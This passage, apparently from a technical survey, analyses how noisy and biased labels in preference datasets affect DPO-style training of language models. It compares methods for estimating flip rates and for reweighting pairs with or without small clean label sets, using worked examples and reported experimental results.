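Noisy labels do set an upper limit on the flip rate. A true preference cannot exceed 100%, so in this example ε cannot be above 26%. If every pair has the same flip rate, the most one-sided pairs set the limit. Where annotators choose the same answer 95% of the time, the flip rate could be anything from zero to 5%. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) calls this partial identifiability in ordinary classification. Content-dependent noise is even harder to estimate, because every pair has its own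 unknown rate. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) call such rates "generally unidentifiable" from noisy feedback alone.

Estimates for Anthropic's dialogue dataset illustrate the problem. Each one depends on a different assumption about what a wrong label looks like.

| Procedure | What it treats as a sign of error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanlab | A classifier's predictions contradict the label | 39% |
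| Hölder-DPO | The trained model gives the label almost no probability | about 25% |
| *RLTHF* | A model prefers the rejected answer | 25% |
| Search over rDPO's settings | None; the search picks the rate with the best test accuracy | 10% |

In *RLTHF* (2025), researchers reversed 25% of the labels because a model ranked the answers the other way. After DPO training, this raised the win rate against the starting model from 51.0% to 55.7%. On a summarisation dataset, where they reversed 20%, it rose from 59.4% to 60.2%. The researchers infer that they corrected more labels than they damaged. That may be right, but a higher win rate does not measure how many of the reversed labels were wrong. They also acknowledge that wrong labels and hard pairs are difficult to tell apart in the model's scores.

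### Assumptions that separate error from disagreement

One way to separate error from disagreement is to find pairs whose right answer is certain, called anchor points in classification. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a user asks to move an appointment to 10 AM and one of the two answers moves it to 2 PM. On such pairs η = 1 and q = 1 − ε, so if annotators choose the right answer 80% of the time, the flip rate is 20%. Once we know the rate, we can solve the formula for q to find the true preference on every other pair. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) describes the general version of this step, which multiplies the noisy probabilities by the inverse of a matrix of error rates.

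But if a person has to confirm that a pair has a certain answer, that person has supplied a clean label. The total-variation paper avoids this by assuming that the data contain clear prototypes of each class, then looking for the "cleanest" true probabilities that fit. For symmetric flips, this means choosing the highest flip rate that the data allow. If the clearest true preference in a dataset is 95% and ε is 10%, the highest recorded share is 86%, and the method overestimates ε as 14%. Anchor points can also lead to an underestimate, because annotators probably make fewer mistakes on obvious pairs than on the rest.

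Another approach is to collect several labels for the same pair. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three informative labels per example are necessary and sufficient to identify that example's error rates. For preference pairs, a label is informative if it is not a coin toss. The proof relies on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal and assumes that each example has one true label. If all annotators also share one symmetric flip rate ε, two labels per pair are enough, since the two labels differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε).

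This doesn't work if people have different preferences. Each new annotator then chooses A with probability q, whatever mixture of taste and error produced q. A thousand annotators would give a close estimate of q but still leave ε unknown.

Asking the same person twice is more informative, because a person's preferences should persist longer than their mistakes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a small study in which people repeated their earlier choice 68% of the time. If each person had a fixed preference and mistakenly chose against it with probability ε, independently each time, their two choices would differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Setting this to 0.32 gives an ε of 20%. People also change their answers when the options are nearly tied, so 20% is closer to an upper bound on the error rate than an estimate of it, unless people repeated the same mistakes.

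Repeated labels must also be independent given the true label. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves that three labels are no longer enough when this condition fails. The paper studies images with several labels each, but annotators who all overrate long answers would cause the same problem.

Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, found such a shared pattern among experts. Ten researchers compared the same 200 pairs of diagrams of the energies electrons can have in a crystal. The team also ranked the crystals with a numerical score. If two experts had departed from the score independently, with error rates e₁ and e₂, they would have disagreed on a share e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) of the comparisons. The actual disagreement was lower for 44 of the 45 pairs of experts. Hard comparisons,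 on which everyone errs more often, can also lower disagreement, so the team checked the size of the gap after allowing for difficulty. They conclude that the experts share a criterion that the score leaves out, though a bias common to all ten would produce the same result.

### Reading the flip rate from a model of choice

A restrictive model of preferences can also separate flips from disagreement. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores determines how often people prefer one to the other. Suppose A scores 2 points above B, and B scores 2 points above C, so A scores 4 points above C. People then prefer A to B 88% of the time, B to C 88% of the time, and A to C 98% of the time. If 10% of labels flip, the recorded shares are 80%, 80% and 89%. A Bradley–Terry model that assumes no flips, fitted to the two 80% figures, would predict 94% for A against C. The recorded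 89% is lower because flips stop any recorded share from rising above 90%, and this shortfall reveals the flips.

Okabe and colleagues rely on this idea. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an extra flip rate to 3,504 expert votes, and estimated that about 5% of the votes were reversed. By comparison, 21% of the votes collected with them disagreed with the numerical score. The team estimated the flip rate on votes held back from training, because the model fitted its training votes almost perfectly and using those would have made flips seem rarer than they were.

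The estimate depends on the model of choice being right. If one person in ten always had the opposite taste to everyone else, the recorded shares in the example would again be 80%, 80% and 89%, and the fitted flip rate would be 10% even though nobody had made a mistake. Okabe and colleagues also tested their estimator by reversing known shares of labels derived from the numerical score. Those labels all have a right answer, so the test leaves out the disagreement between people that makes the flip rate hard to identify.

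Hölder-DPO's estimates also depend on its assumptions, and without knowing the true rate for the film reviews, a user could not have told which of its settings to trust.

### Twenty per cent or eighty

Replacing ε by 1 − ε and η by 1 − η leaves q unchanged, so a dataset in which 90% prefer A and 20% of labels flip has the same recorded share for A, 74%, as one in which 10% prefer A and 80% of labels flip. Repeated labels do not distinguish the two cases, because annotators who are nearly always wrong agree with one another as often as annotators who are nearly always right. Okabe and colleagues therefore restrict their flip rate to below one half.

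This assumption is mild for a whole dataset, and a few clean labels are enough to test it. If 20% of labels are flipped, most of the recorded labels will be right in 94% of random samples of five pairs. The assumption is riskier when applied to a single kind of pair. For example, annotators who cannot judge legal advice might choose the confident wrong answer more often than the correct one, even though most labels in the dataset are right.

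PerpCorrect has the same ambiguity. It fits two mirror-image curves to the perplexity differences, and swapping the curves while replacing ε with 1 − ε gives the same fit. Training the helper on clean pairs resolves this because the helper learns to assign lower perplexity to the better answers, so the curve on the negative side represents the correct labels.

### Measuring the flip rate with clean labels

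The direct way to measure label noise is to carefully relabel a random sample of pairs from the noisy dataset and count how many labels change. A clean set from another source would not allow this count, because it has no noisy labels to compare with.

With n relabelled pairs, the standard error of the estimate is √(ε(1 − ε)/n), and the 95% margin of error is about twice that. For a true flip rate of 30%, the margins are:

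| Relabelled pairs | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 200 | ±6 points |
| 500 | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

Fifty pairs are enough to tell a fairly clean dataset from a very noisy one but not to set rDPO's flip rate safely. In the earlier example with η = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, the rDPO loss has a finite minimum only if the assumed rate is below 34%. Nearly a third of the time, an estimate from 50 pairs will be at or above that limit. Keeping the margin of error within four points takes about 500 pairs. Measuring separate rates for long and short answers takes even more, since with two groups of 25 pairs each margin widens to about 18 points.

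Other corrections tolerate a rough estimate better. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) corrects noisy rewards for GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The paper proves that errors in the estimated flip rates act as a scaling factor in its bound. If the true rates are 20% in each direction and the estimates are 30%, that factor is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The researchers note that nobody supplies these rates in practice, and they estimate one pair for all prompts.

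Counting changed labels goes wrong when people disagree. Suppose η = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, and the person who relabels each pair makes no mistakes but has tastes typical of the population. That person's label will differ from the recorded one on 0.74 × 0.1 + 0.26 × 0.9 = 31% of pairs, not 20%. Clean labels can fix this if two people relabel each pair. Let m be the share of pairs on which a clean label differs from the recorded one, and c the share on which two clean labels differ from each other. Under symmetric flips,

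ε = (m − c)/(1 − 2c).

In the example, c = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, so ε = (0.308 − 0.18)/0.64 = 20%. The formula holds even if some pairs are more divisive than others, because m and c both average over the pairs. But it requires the careful annotators to have the same range of tastes as the original ones. If experts relabel what ordinary users labelled, any difference in taste between the two groups will count as error.

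### Clean labels and flip rates that vary

Gold loss correction, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, can use clean examples that have no noisy labels. It trains a model on the noisy data, runs the model on the trusted examples, and averages its predictions for each true class. If flips are symmetric and every trusted pair has a clear right answer, a model that has learned q gives that answer an average probability of 1 − ε. The corrected loss takes its flip rates from these averages.

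Pan and colleagues compared CleanRM with 20 other methods, including this one. Their experiments used single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs. They flipped the training labels at rates that varied with the answer and kept 5% of the clean training data as the trusted set. CleanRM trains a small network to predict two flip rates for each answer, one for flips from good to bad and one for the reverse. It uses these rates to undo the flips on average, and adjusts the rates until the corrected labels resemble the trusted ones on similar answers.

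The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a reward model explains. The two middle columns average over all the rivals of each kind.

| Dataset | 12 methods without clean labels | 8 earlier methods with clean labels | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.168 | 0.163 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.429 | 0.442 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.728 | 0.735 | 0.803 |

Pan and colleagues write that methods with clean labels generally do better than those without, but on these averages the difference is tiny, and on HelpSteer the methods without clean labels did better. Gold loss correction, which estimates one flip rate per class, scored below the average of the methods without clean labels on all three datasets. When the researchers restricted CleanRM to a single flip rate, its R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100. Having clean labels therefore mattered less than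 using them to estimate how the flip rate varies.

The simulation probably favours CleanRM, since another reward model's predictions determined which labels were flipped, and a network using similar features could learn that pattern easily. Adding clean labels helped little when 5% of labels were flipped, but helped clearly more when 15% were. At every noise level tested, the benefit levelled off once around 60% of the trusted set was used.

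### Choosing settings on noisy labels

To choose between models, a developer needs only to know which is better. Let a be a model's true accuracy, the share of pairs on which it agrees with the correct label. Under symmetric flips, the model also agrees with the recorded label if it is right and the label has not flipped, or if it is wrong and the label has. Its measured accuracy is therefore

(1 − ε)a + ε(1 − a) = ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

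With 30% of labels flipped, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 66% on the noisy labels, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 62%. The better model stays ahead for any flip rate ε below one half, so we can rank the two without knowing ε.

Noise has shrunk the gap from ten points to four, so detecting it takes more pairs. Suppose that both models judge the same validation pairs and disagree on 20% of them. With clean labels, about 73 pairs would put the expected gap at 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance. With 30% of the labels flipped (ε = 0.3), it takes about 480. The ratio is close to 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in the bound for rDPO. Developers usually have far more than 480 noisy labels available.

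Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove a more general result for classification with any number of classes. They assume that the chance of each error depends only on the true class, and that the correct label is always the most likely one to be recorded. A perfect classifier then has the highest possible accuracy on noisy labels, 1 − ε. They also show that, with 1,000 noisy validation examples, accuracy on the whole noisy distribution is at most 4.8 points below the measured figure, with 99% confidence. The guarantee is weaker for true accuracy, because with two classes and 30% symmetric flips, 4.8 points of noisy accuracy correspond to 12 points of true accuracy.

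Noisy validation can also help decide when to stop training. Chen and colleagues describe networks that fit every training label, including the flipped ones, and then reproduce the errors on new examples. With 20% of labels flipped, such a network has a true accuracy of about 80% but scores 68% against noisy labels. A network that learned only the correct pattern would score 80%, so a fall in accuracy on held-out noisy labels is a usable warning of memorisation. In their experiments, picking the network with the highest noisy validation accuracy and using it to train a second one improved on many standard methods, including on a clothing dataset with naturally occurring errors.

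This works for accuracy but not for every measure. The DPO loss on noisy validation labels is lowest when the model's preference equals q, not η. With η = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, a model that gives A a probability of 74% has a noisy loss of 0.57, while a model with the correct 90% has a loss of 0.68, so a developer who compared losses would reject the correct model. On clean labels, the correct model has the lower loss, 0.33 compared with 0.41. Correcting the validation loss would fix this but requires knowing the flip rate. Noisy labels can therefore help developers choose a model that ranks answers well, but they cannot confirm that its preferences have the right strength.

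### When shared bias picks the wrong model

Directional flips can reverse the ranking of two models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a bias towards long answers among the common sources of error in preference data. Suppose the shorter answer is better in half of all pairs. As in the earlier example, hurried annotators flip the label on 40% of the pairs where the shorter answer is better and on 5% of those where the longer one is. One model picks the better answer in 85% of both kinds of pair. The other always picks correctly when the longer answer is better, but only half the time when the shorter one is.

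| Model | True accuracy | Measured, longer answer better | Measured, shorter answer better | Measured, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 85% | 81.5% | 57% | 69.3% |
| Favours length | 75% | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |

The worse model scores three points higher on the noisy validation set, and adding more noisy pairs would only make that result look more certain. If the two models make their mistakes independently, about 120 clean pairs would be enough for the expected gap to favour the better model and reach the threshold of significance.

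This does not contradict the theorem of Chen and colleagues, which applies here if the two classes are "longer answer better" and "shorter answer better". A perfect model would still rank first, with a measured accuracy of 77.5%. But in practice people choose between imperfect models, and under these flip rates a mistake on a pair where the longer answer is better lowers measured accuracy 4.5 times as much as a mistake on a pair where the shorter answer is better. If annotators flipped 60% of the labels on pairs where the shorter answer is better, even the perfect model would score only 67.5%, while a model that always chose the longer answer would score 77.5%.

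The textbook recommends evaluation that controls for length, and separate accuracies like those in the table would at least show the difference between the models. They would not show which model is better, because noisy labels look the same whether annotators overrate long answers or people really like them. The developer must also think to check for length, whereas a random sample of clean pairs can expose a bias that nobody suspected.

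### The theory of small trusted sets

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies how much a few verified examples can help when much of a dataset is unreliable. An unknown share α of a large dataset is genuine, and the rest could be anything, even examples chosen by an adversary. If α is one half, the false data may be a shifted copy of the genuine data. There are then two equally plausible answers, and no method can choose between them from the data alone.

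A method may still produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. It can then use verified examples to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of verified examples needed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so choosing among 1,000 candidates takes about three times as many as choosing among ten. They call this the semi-verified model.

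The length example fits this theory. Either people like long answers or annotators overrate them, and checking a modest number of pairs can show which. The theory may also help explain why 50 clean pairs were enough for PerpCorrect on Golden HH, if those pairs only had to show that GPT-4's style was the difference that mattered.

The theory does not guarantee that 50 pairs will be enough elsewhere. Charikar and colleagues point out that verified examples help extract information from untrusted data only if some of that data is genuine. Verified examples also can't help select a model that isn't among the candidates. If every candidate treats medical emergencies like ordinary questions, choosing the best one will not fix how emergencies are handled.

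The accuracy of the list matters too. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates, so the final answer was rough even when the trusted examples picked the best one. It works on making these lists more accurate for estimating averages, and notes that the best way to combine trusted and untrusted data had been posed as an open question. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) applies the semi-verified model to crowd labels, but for learning simple threshold rules. None of these results covers training a language model on preference pairs.

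### Do loss-based methods rely on clean labels?

Kong and colleagues introduce PerpCorrect by contrasting it with loss-based methods, which they say use a clean validation set to adjust the loss. They say cDPO and rDPO both estimate the flip rate by cross-validation on such a set. Fujisawa and colleagues similarly say that many existing methods require clean validation data, and cite rDPO and PerpCorrect.

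This is wrong about the rDPO paper, because Chowdhury and colleagues chose the rate for their dialogue experiment using ordinary, unverified test labels.

Kong and colleagues' claim is more defensible if they mean that a user needs outside information to find the true flip rate, since noisy labels alone leave a range of possible rates. Clean pairs can narrow that range, but so could anchor points, repeated judgements by the same people or a trusted model of choice. Cross-validation on clean labels is a poor way to find the rate, because under symmetric flips accuracy cannot identify it even when every validation label is correct. Relabelling a sample and counting how many of the original labels were wrong would estimate the rate directly.

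PerpCorrect depends more heavily on clean labels than rDPO does. Without clean labels, its helper cannot distinguish correct labels from flipped ones, whereas a user of rDPO can at least guess a low flip rate.

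## Learning sample weights with and without clean labels

PerpCorrect uses its clean pairs to find wrong labels before the final training run. Two-level training uses clean pairs during the run, to determine how a small second network sets the sample weight of each preference pair. Fixed rules such as Dr. DPO's need no clean pairs, but someone has to choose the shape of the rule. PACMR-DPO, a method from July 2026, learns the weights without clean labels by testing whether the model's preferences are consistent.

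### How the two levels interact

One round of two-level training has four steps:

1. The weight network assigns weights to a batch of noisy pairs, and the language model takes a trial step on the weighted loss.
2. The trial model's loss on a batch of clean pairs shows how good the step was.
3. The weight network moves in the direction that would have made this clean loss lower.
4. The language model goes back to where it was and takes the real step with the new weights.

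If θ stands for the language model's parameters, the trial step is θ̂ = θ − (α/n) Σ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ, where α is the step size, n the batch size, and wᵢ and ℓᵢ the weight and loss of pair i. Raising wᵢ slightly therefore changes the clean loss at the rate

−(α/n) ∇L_val(θ̂)ᵀ∇ℓᵢ(θ).

A pair gains weight if training on it moves the model in a direction that also lowers the clean loss. Apart from the step size, this rule is the influence formula without the Hessian, recomputed as the model changes.

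### Origins in image recognition

*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) introduced this scheme without a weight network. For each batch, they started all weights at zero, took one step to lower the clean loss, and reset any negative weights to zero. Training took about three times as long as usual.

They argue that the problem is "inherently ill-defined" without an unbiased validation set. If labels are wrong, high-loss examples should get less weight, but if some classes are rare, they should get more. The training data alone may not be enough to tell which case applies. The same conflict arose earlier, when correct labels on medical emergencies looked like flipped labels on ordinary questions.

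Their main tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with 40% of the labels changed. In one version, the wrong labels were spread over all classes, and the clean set had 1,000 images. In the other, all the mislabelled images were assigned to a single class, and the clean set had ten images per class. The table shows test accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10, all classes | CIFAR-100, all classes | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class |
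|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.0% | 50.7% | 59.5% | 37.8% |
| Random weights | 86.1% | 58.0% | 69.5% | 36.6% |
| Ordinary, then clean images | 78.7% | 54.5% | 82.8% | 54.2% |
| Learned weights | 86.9% | 61.3% | 86.7% | 59.3% |

When the label errors on CIFAR-10 were spread evenly across classes, random weights did almost as well as learned ones. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights prevent overfitting. The clean images made a much larger difference when all the wrong labels named the same class. In that setting, cutting the clean set to 15 images lowered accuracy by only about 2%, and having more than 100 brought no further gain.

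*Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) added the weight network, which has one hidden layer of 100 units and turns an example's loss into a weight between 0 and 1. The experiments used 1,000 clean images to handle label noise on CIFAR and ten per class to handle rare classes. For Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs whose labels come from sellers' descriptions, they used 7,000 clean images, and accuracy rose from 68.9% to 73.7%.

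The shape of the learned rule depended on the data and did not have to be specified in advance. As the loss increased, weights fell when labels were wrong and rose when classes were rare. On Clothing1M they rose and then fell, which favours hard examples but not the very hardest.

Clean labels were sometimes more useful for loss correction than for learning sample weights. With 40% of labels flipped to a similar class, gold loss correction, which uses trusted examples to estimate flip rates, reached 88.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 62.2% on CIFAR-100. Meta-Weight-Net reached 87.5% and 58.6%. Because its weights depend only on the loss, it gives a wrong label and a correct but surprising one the same weight if their losses are equal.

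### The weights that would undo the noise

Qu and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, two-level training on noisy preferences leads to the same margins as DPO on clean ones. As before, η is the share of correct labels that favour answer A, q is the share of recorded labels that do, and u is the model's margin in favour of A. Let labels for A have weight g⁺ and labels for B have weight g⁻. The average weighted loss on the pair is

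−q g⁺ log σ(u) − (1 − q) g⁻ log σ(−u).

Setting its derivative to zero gives the margin that training would reach:

u = log[q/(1 − q)] + log(g⁺/g⁻).

The loss on clean labels is lowest at u = log[η/(1 − η)]. Since the ratio g⁺/g⁻ can be any positive number, some choice of weights reaches exactly that margin:

g⁺/g⁻ = [η/(1 − η)] × [(1 − q)/q].

With η = 0.9 and a flip rate of 20%, q is 0.74 and the ratio is 9 × 0.26/0.74 ≈ 3.2. The weights can be η/q = 1.22 for each label for A and (1 − η)/(1 − q) = 0.38 for each label for B. Out of 100 labels, the 74 for A then count as 90 and the 26 for B as 10. Like rDPO, ideal weighting restores the balance without identifying the flipped labels.

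The theorem assumes that a pair's chance of entering the clean set or the training set does not depend on which answer is correct, and that every possible pair has some chance of entering both. The true preference η for a given pair is then the same in both sets. The clean set may contain more legal questions than the training set, but it can't leave them out. Selecting only pairs in which the shorter answer won, as Min and colleagues did to find length bias, would violate the first assumption.

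The proof also allows each preference pair its own two weights and uses the exact population average of the clean loss. Anyone with that much clean data could train on it directly and ignore the noisy labels. Qu and colleagues therefore present the theorem as an ideal result about what reweighting could achieve. It does not show that a few hundred clean pairs are enough to find the right weights.

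### Consistency under translation as a substitute

In practice, PACMR-DPO uses a small weight network that takes as inputs the margin in favour of the recorded choice, which stands in for the unknown true preference, and the sum of the two answers' implicit rewards. The network outputs two numbers, a and b, and the sample weight is σ(au + b).

To guide this network without clean labels, the method translates prompts from English to Chinese and back. This changes the wording but should preserve the meaning, so the model should still prefer the same answer. The method leaves the answers unchanged because rewriting them might change which one is better.

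If the model gives one answer a probability of at least 60% under the original prompt, that answer becomes a temporary label, called a pseudo-label. The method skips pairs on which the model is less certain. The outer loss is −log of the probability the model gives the same answer under the translated prompt. The loss is 0.36 if that probability is 70% and 0.92 if it is 40%.

The recorded labels affect this outer loss only through the model, which trains on them. The theorem does not cover the substitute either. With clean labels, the outer loss is lowest when the model's preference equals η. With pseudo-labels, a model that gives the answer 70% probability under both prompts has a loss of 0.36, while one that gives it 95% under both has a loss of 0.05. The substitute loss is therefore lower for models that are more certain, as well as for those that are more consistent, even where people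 disagree.

Computing the effect of every sample weight exactly would take a lot of memory. Qu and colleagues instead shift the model's parameters slightly along the outer gradient, then equally far in the opposite direction, and measure how each training pair's loss differs between the two settings. This requires only two extra evaluations of the batch. They also update the weight network only every ten steps and train a small set of added parameters instead of the whole language model.

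### Translation against clean labels

The experiments trained Llama-2-7B on about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and 152,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data (HH), with 20, 30 or 40% of labels flipped at random. GPT-5.1 compared each trained model's answers with those of plain DPO on 800 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie.

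Qu and colleagues also built a version called MWN-DPO, which has the same weight network but trains it with the DPO loss on clean pairs. The table shows the win rates over DPO for both versions and for a fixed weight of σ(u). The last two columns show wins minus losses, which, unlike the win rate, distinguishes ties from losses.

| Task and flips | Fixed weight | Clean labels | Translation | Net wins, clean labels | Net wins, translation |
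|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 55.0% | 52.8% | 61.6% | 41.4 | 47.6 |
| TL;DR, 30% | 61.5% | 61.9% | 61.1% | 52.4 | 52.6 |
| TL;DR, 40% | 49.4% | 62.6% | 61.1% | 52.9 | 49.5 |
| HH, 20% | 62.6% | 58.9% | 65.1% | 41.0 | 44.9 |
| HH, 30% | 63.9% | 73.4% | 74.0% | 59.0 | 60.8 |
| HH, 40% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 40.6% | 22.9 | 24.0 |

With 20% flips, translation did clearly better than clean labels, but in the other four cases the difference was too small to matter. Both versions beat DPO in the last row despite their low win rates. The translation version, for example, won 41% of those comparisons, lost 17% and tied the rest.

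A win rate from 800 prompts has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and results also vary between training runs. Qu and colleagues tested both the fixed weight and Dr. DPO's default, which are nearly the same rule. The two methods' win rates differed by up to three points, which gives a rough measure of this variation.

With 20% flips, the clean-label version also did worse than the fixed weight, which uses no steering. This suggests a problem with the clean set or its settings, so translation's lead there may be partly due to a weak baseline.

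The clean labels were only partly checked. The clean sets had 256 pairs for TL;DR and 512 for HH, drawn from different categories of the training data. Qu and colleagues had three language models judge each pair and reversed the label when all three considered it wrong. "Clean" labels are therefore the dataset's original labels with these corrections and no added flips. An original error survived if at least one model agreed with it, and a bias shared by all three could have introduced new errors. Qu and colleagues add that such small sets may not represent the full range of preferences, and they do not conclude that clean labels are ineffective.

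The two versions also differed in more than the steering signal. On HH, the clean-label version's weight network had twice the learning rate. The researchers also chose the 60% threshold for pseudo-labels after comparing three values on the same win rates. On TL;DR with 20% flips, thresholds of 55% and 70% led to win rates of 54.6% and 50.9%, close to the clean-label version's 52.8%. Most of translation's nine-point lead in that test therefore depends on a threshold chosen partly on the basis of GPT-5.1's verdicts.

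The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that, when flips are random and the weights depend only on two quantities from the model, a few hundred partly checked labels are no better than translation for learning the weights. Random flips require only a simple rule that gives more weight to labels that match the model's predictions, and either signal is enough to learn such a rule.

### How well the weights separate flipped pairs

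The learned weights distinguish flipped pairs from the rest less well as noise increases. The last column of the table shows the share of the total weight that falls on flipped pairs, which would equal the flip rate if the weights were random.

| Task and flips | Mean weight, unflipped | Mean weight, flipped | Gap | Flipped pairs' share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 10% |
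| TL;DR, 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 20% |
| TL;DR, 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 33% |
| HH, 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 15% |
| HH, 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 24% |
| HH, 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 39% |

As in Luo and colleagues' experiments, a better win rate does not require good detection of flipped pairs. On HH with 40% flips, the weights barely separated flipped pairs from the rest, yet the model still beat DPO more often than it lost. rDPO, which does not distinguish between pairs, had almost the same win rate there (41.4%). The highest win rate in the study, 74%, came from a run in which the weights lowered the flipped pairs' share only from 30% to 24%.

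The noise makes detection harder because it weakens the margins that the weights depend on. With 40% symmetric flips, an answer that everyone prefers is recorded as preferred only 60% of the time on average. A model that matched the recorded preferences exactly would produce almost no pseudo-labels at a 60% threshold. The method can work at this noise level only if reweighting or overfitting makes some of the model's preferences stronger than the recorded ones.

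### Biases that survive translation

A model can be consistently wrong. In the earlier example of hurried annotators, 60% of correct labels favoured the shorter answer, but 62% of recorded labels favoured the longer one. Translating the prompt does not change the length of the answers, so a model that has learned to prefer longer answers will probably do so under both prompts.

The outer loss would then favour the biased model. The table compares the biased model with one that has the correct preference, assuming translation leaves both models' probabilities unchanged.

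| Model | Loss under translation | Loss on clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| Biased: 62% for the longer answer | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Correct: 60% for the shorter answer | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The correct model scores better on clean labels, but the biased model scores slightly better on the translation test because it is more certain. Making the biased model even more certain would lower its loss further.

Qu and colleagues' own check of the translation test contains many consistent errors. They took a DPO model trained on the original labels and examined the pairs on which it was at least 60% certain:

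| | TL;DR | HH |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs certain enough to keep | 70.9% | 56.3% |
| Pseudo-labels that match the dataset | 82.7% | 75.6% |
| Same preference after translation | 94.1% | 97.2% |

On HH, 24.4% of the pseudo-labels contradicted the dataset, but translation changed the model's preference on only 2.8% of pairs. At least 21.6% of the pairs therefore had pseudo-labels that contradicted the dataset and stayed the same after translation. On TL;DR the figure was at least 11.4%. Some of these pseudo-labels may be right and the dataset wrong, but we can't tell which from this test. The test was also an easy case, since the model had not trained on added flips. Raising the threshold to 70% lowers the minimum share of these consistent disagreements to 14.9% on HH and 9.7% on TL;DR, but keeps only 28% of the HH pairs and 45% of the TL;DR pairs.

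A different transformation, such as padding an answer without adding content, could expose a length bias. But using it would require someone to decide that padding should not make an answer better. Clean labels are one way to supply that judgement about preferences.

Clean labels might not be enough to correct the bias either. The weight network takes the margin and the reward sum as inputs, but not the length of the answers. Correcting random flips requires less weight on labels that contradict the model's prediction, but correcting the length bias requires more weight on those labels when the shorter answer won. Because the network cannot distinguish the two cases, its weights have to be a compromise between them. Qu and colleagues tested only random flips, although their theory allows for different flip rates in the two directions. In the image experiments of Ren and colleagues, clean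 examples helped most when the errors went in the same direction, so the comparison between translation and clean labels leaves out the kind of noise where clean labels probably matter most.

### Richer inputs and ordinary validation labels

Two other methods from 2026 give the weight network more information about each preference pair. *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) combines PerpCorrect's perplexity difference, recomputed during training, with the DPO loss and the model's uncertainty about each token as it generates an answer. It uses a small clean set to guide the weights.

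On Golden HH with 30% of labels flipped, the combination had a reward accuracy of 97.1%, compared with 95.8% for the perplexity difference alone, 88.4% for the loss alone and 84.7% for uncertainty alone. All four versions used clean labels in the same way, so the choice of inputs matters. But the combination beat the best single signal by only 1.3 points, on a dataset where flipped labels are unusually easy to spot. *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself* also reports gains on data where people naturally disagree, including votes from Chatbot Arena.

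*Learning Temporally-Aware Sample Weights for Preference Optimization* (Li, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) introduces MetaPO, which also uses each pair's history to set its weight. Its inputs are the margin, how much the margin has fluctuated during training, and how far the model has moved from its starting point, each with a running average. A formula with only seven adjustable numbers turns these inputs into a weight. A pair that the model has ranked correctly throughout training gets more weight than one whose ranking keeps changing.

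The validation set for MetaPO is a random 3% of the training data, between 1,830 and 4,830 pairs, balanced by difficulty. It keeps the dataset's own labels, with no extra checking. For Llama-3-8B, these labels came from a reward model. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 47.5% with DPO and 51.6% with MetaPO. When the researchers changed the validation set, MetaPO's win rate changed as follows:

| Validation set | Win rate |
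|---|---|
| 500 pairs | 50.3% |
| 1,000 pairs | 50.9% |
| 2,000 pairs | 51.6% |
| 10,000 pairs | 51.6% |
| Default set, 10% of labels corrupted | 50.9% |
| Default set, 20% of labels corrupted | 49.8% |

MetaPO therefore works with ordinary labels, though corrupting another 20% of them removes almost half of its gain over DPO. This fits the earlier result for random errors in validation labels, but the test does not cover errors that favour one kind of answer.

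A related method, *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025), also uses new answers generated by the model being trained. When the model's preference differs from the recorded one, a learned weight shifts influence from the recorded pair to the new answers. Whether this helps depends on both the weight and the preferences assigned to the new answers.

MetaPO can sometimes detect an error that translation would miss, because it compares the trained model with the starting model. In one training pair, the prompt asks for the capital of France, and the label favours a flowery paragraph over the answer "Paris". Translating the question would leave that preference in place. MetaPO reduced the pair's weight to 0.27 because the trained model was moving further from the starting model, which preferred the short answer. If the starting model had also preferred flowery answers, MetaPO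 would not have had this signal.

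## When the need for clean labels is a practical limit

PerpCorrect, CleanRM and most two-level training methods ask their users for a small set of correctly labelled preference pairs. That is a reasonable request if four claims are true:

1. Each pair in the set has a correct label.
2. People can supply those labels at a modest cost.
3. A small set represents the data that needs cleaning.
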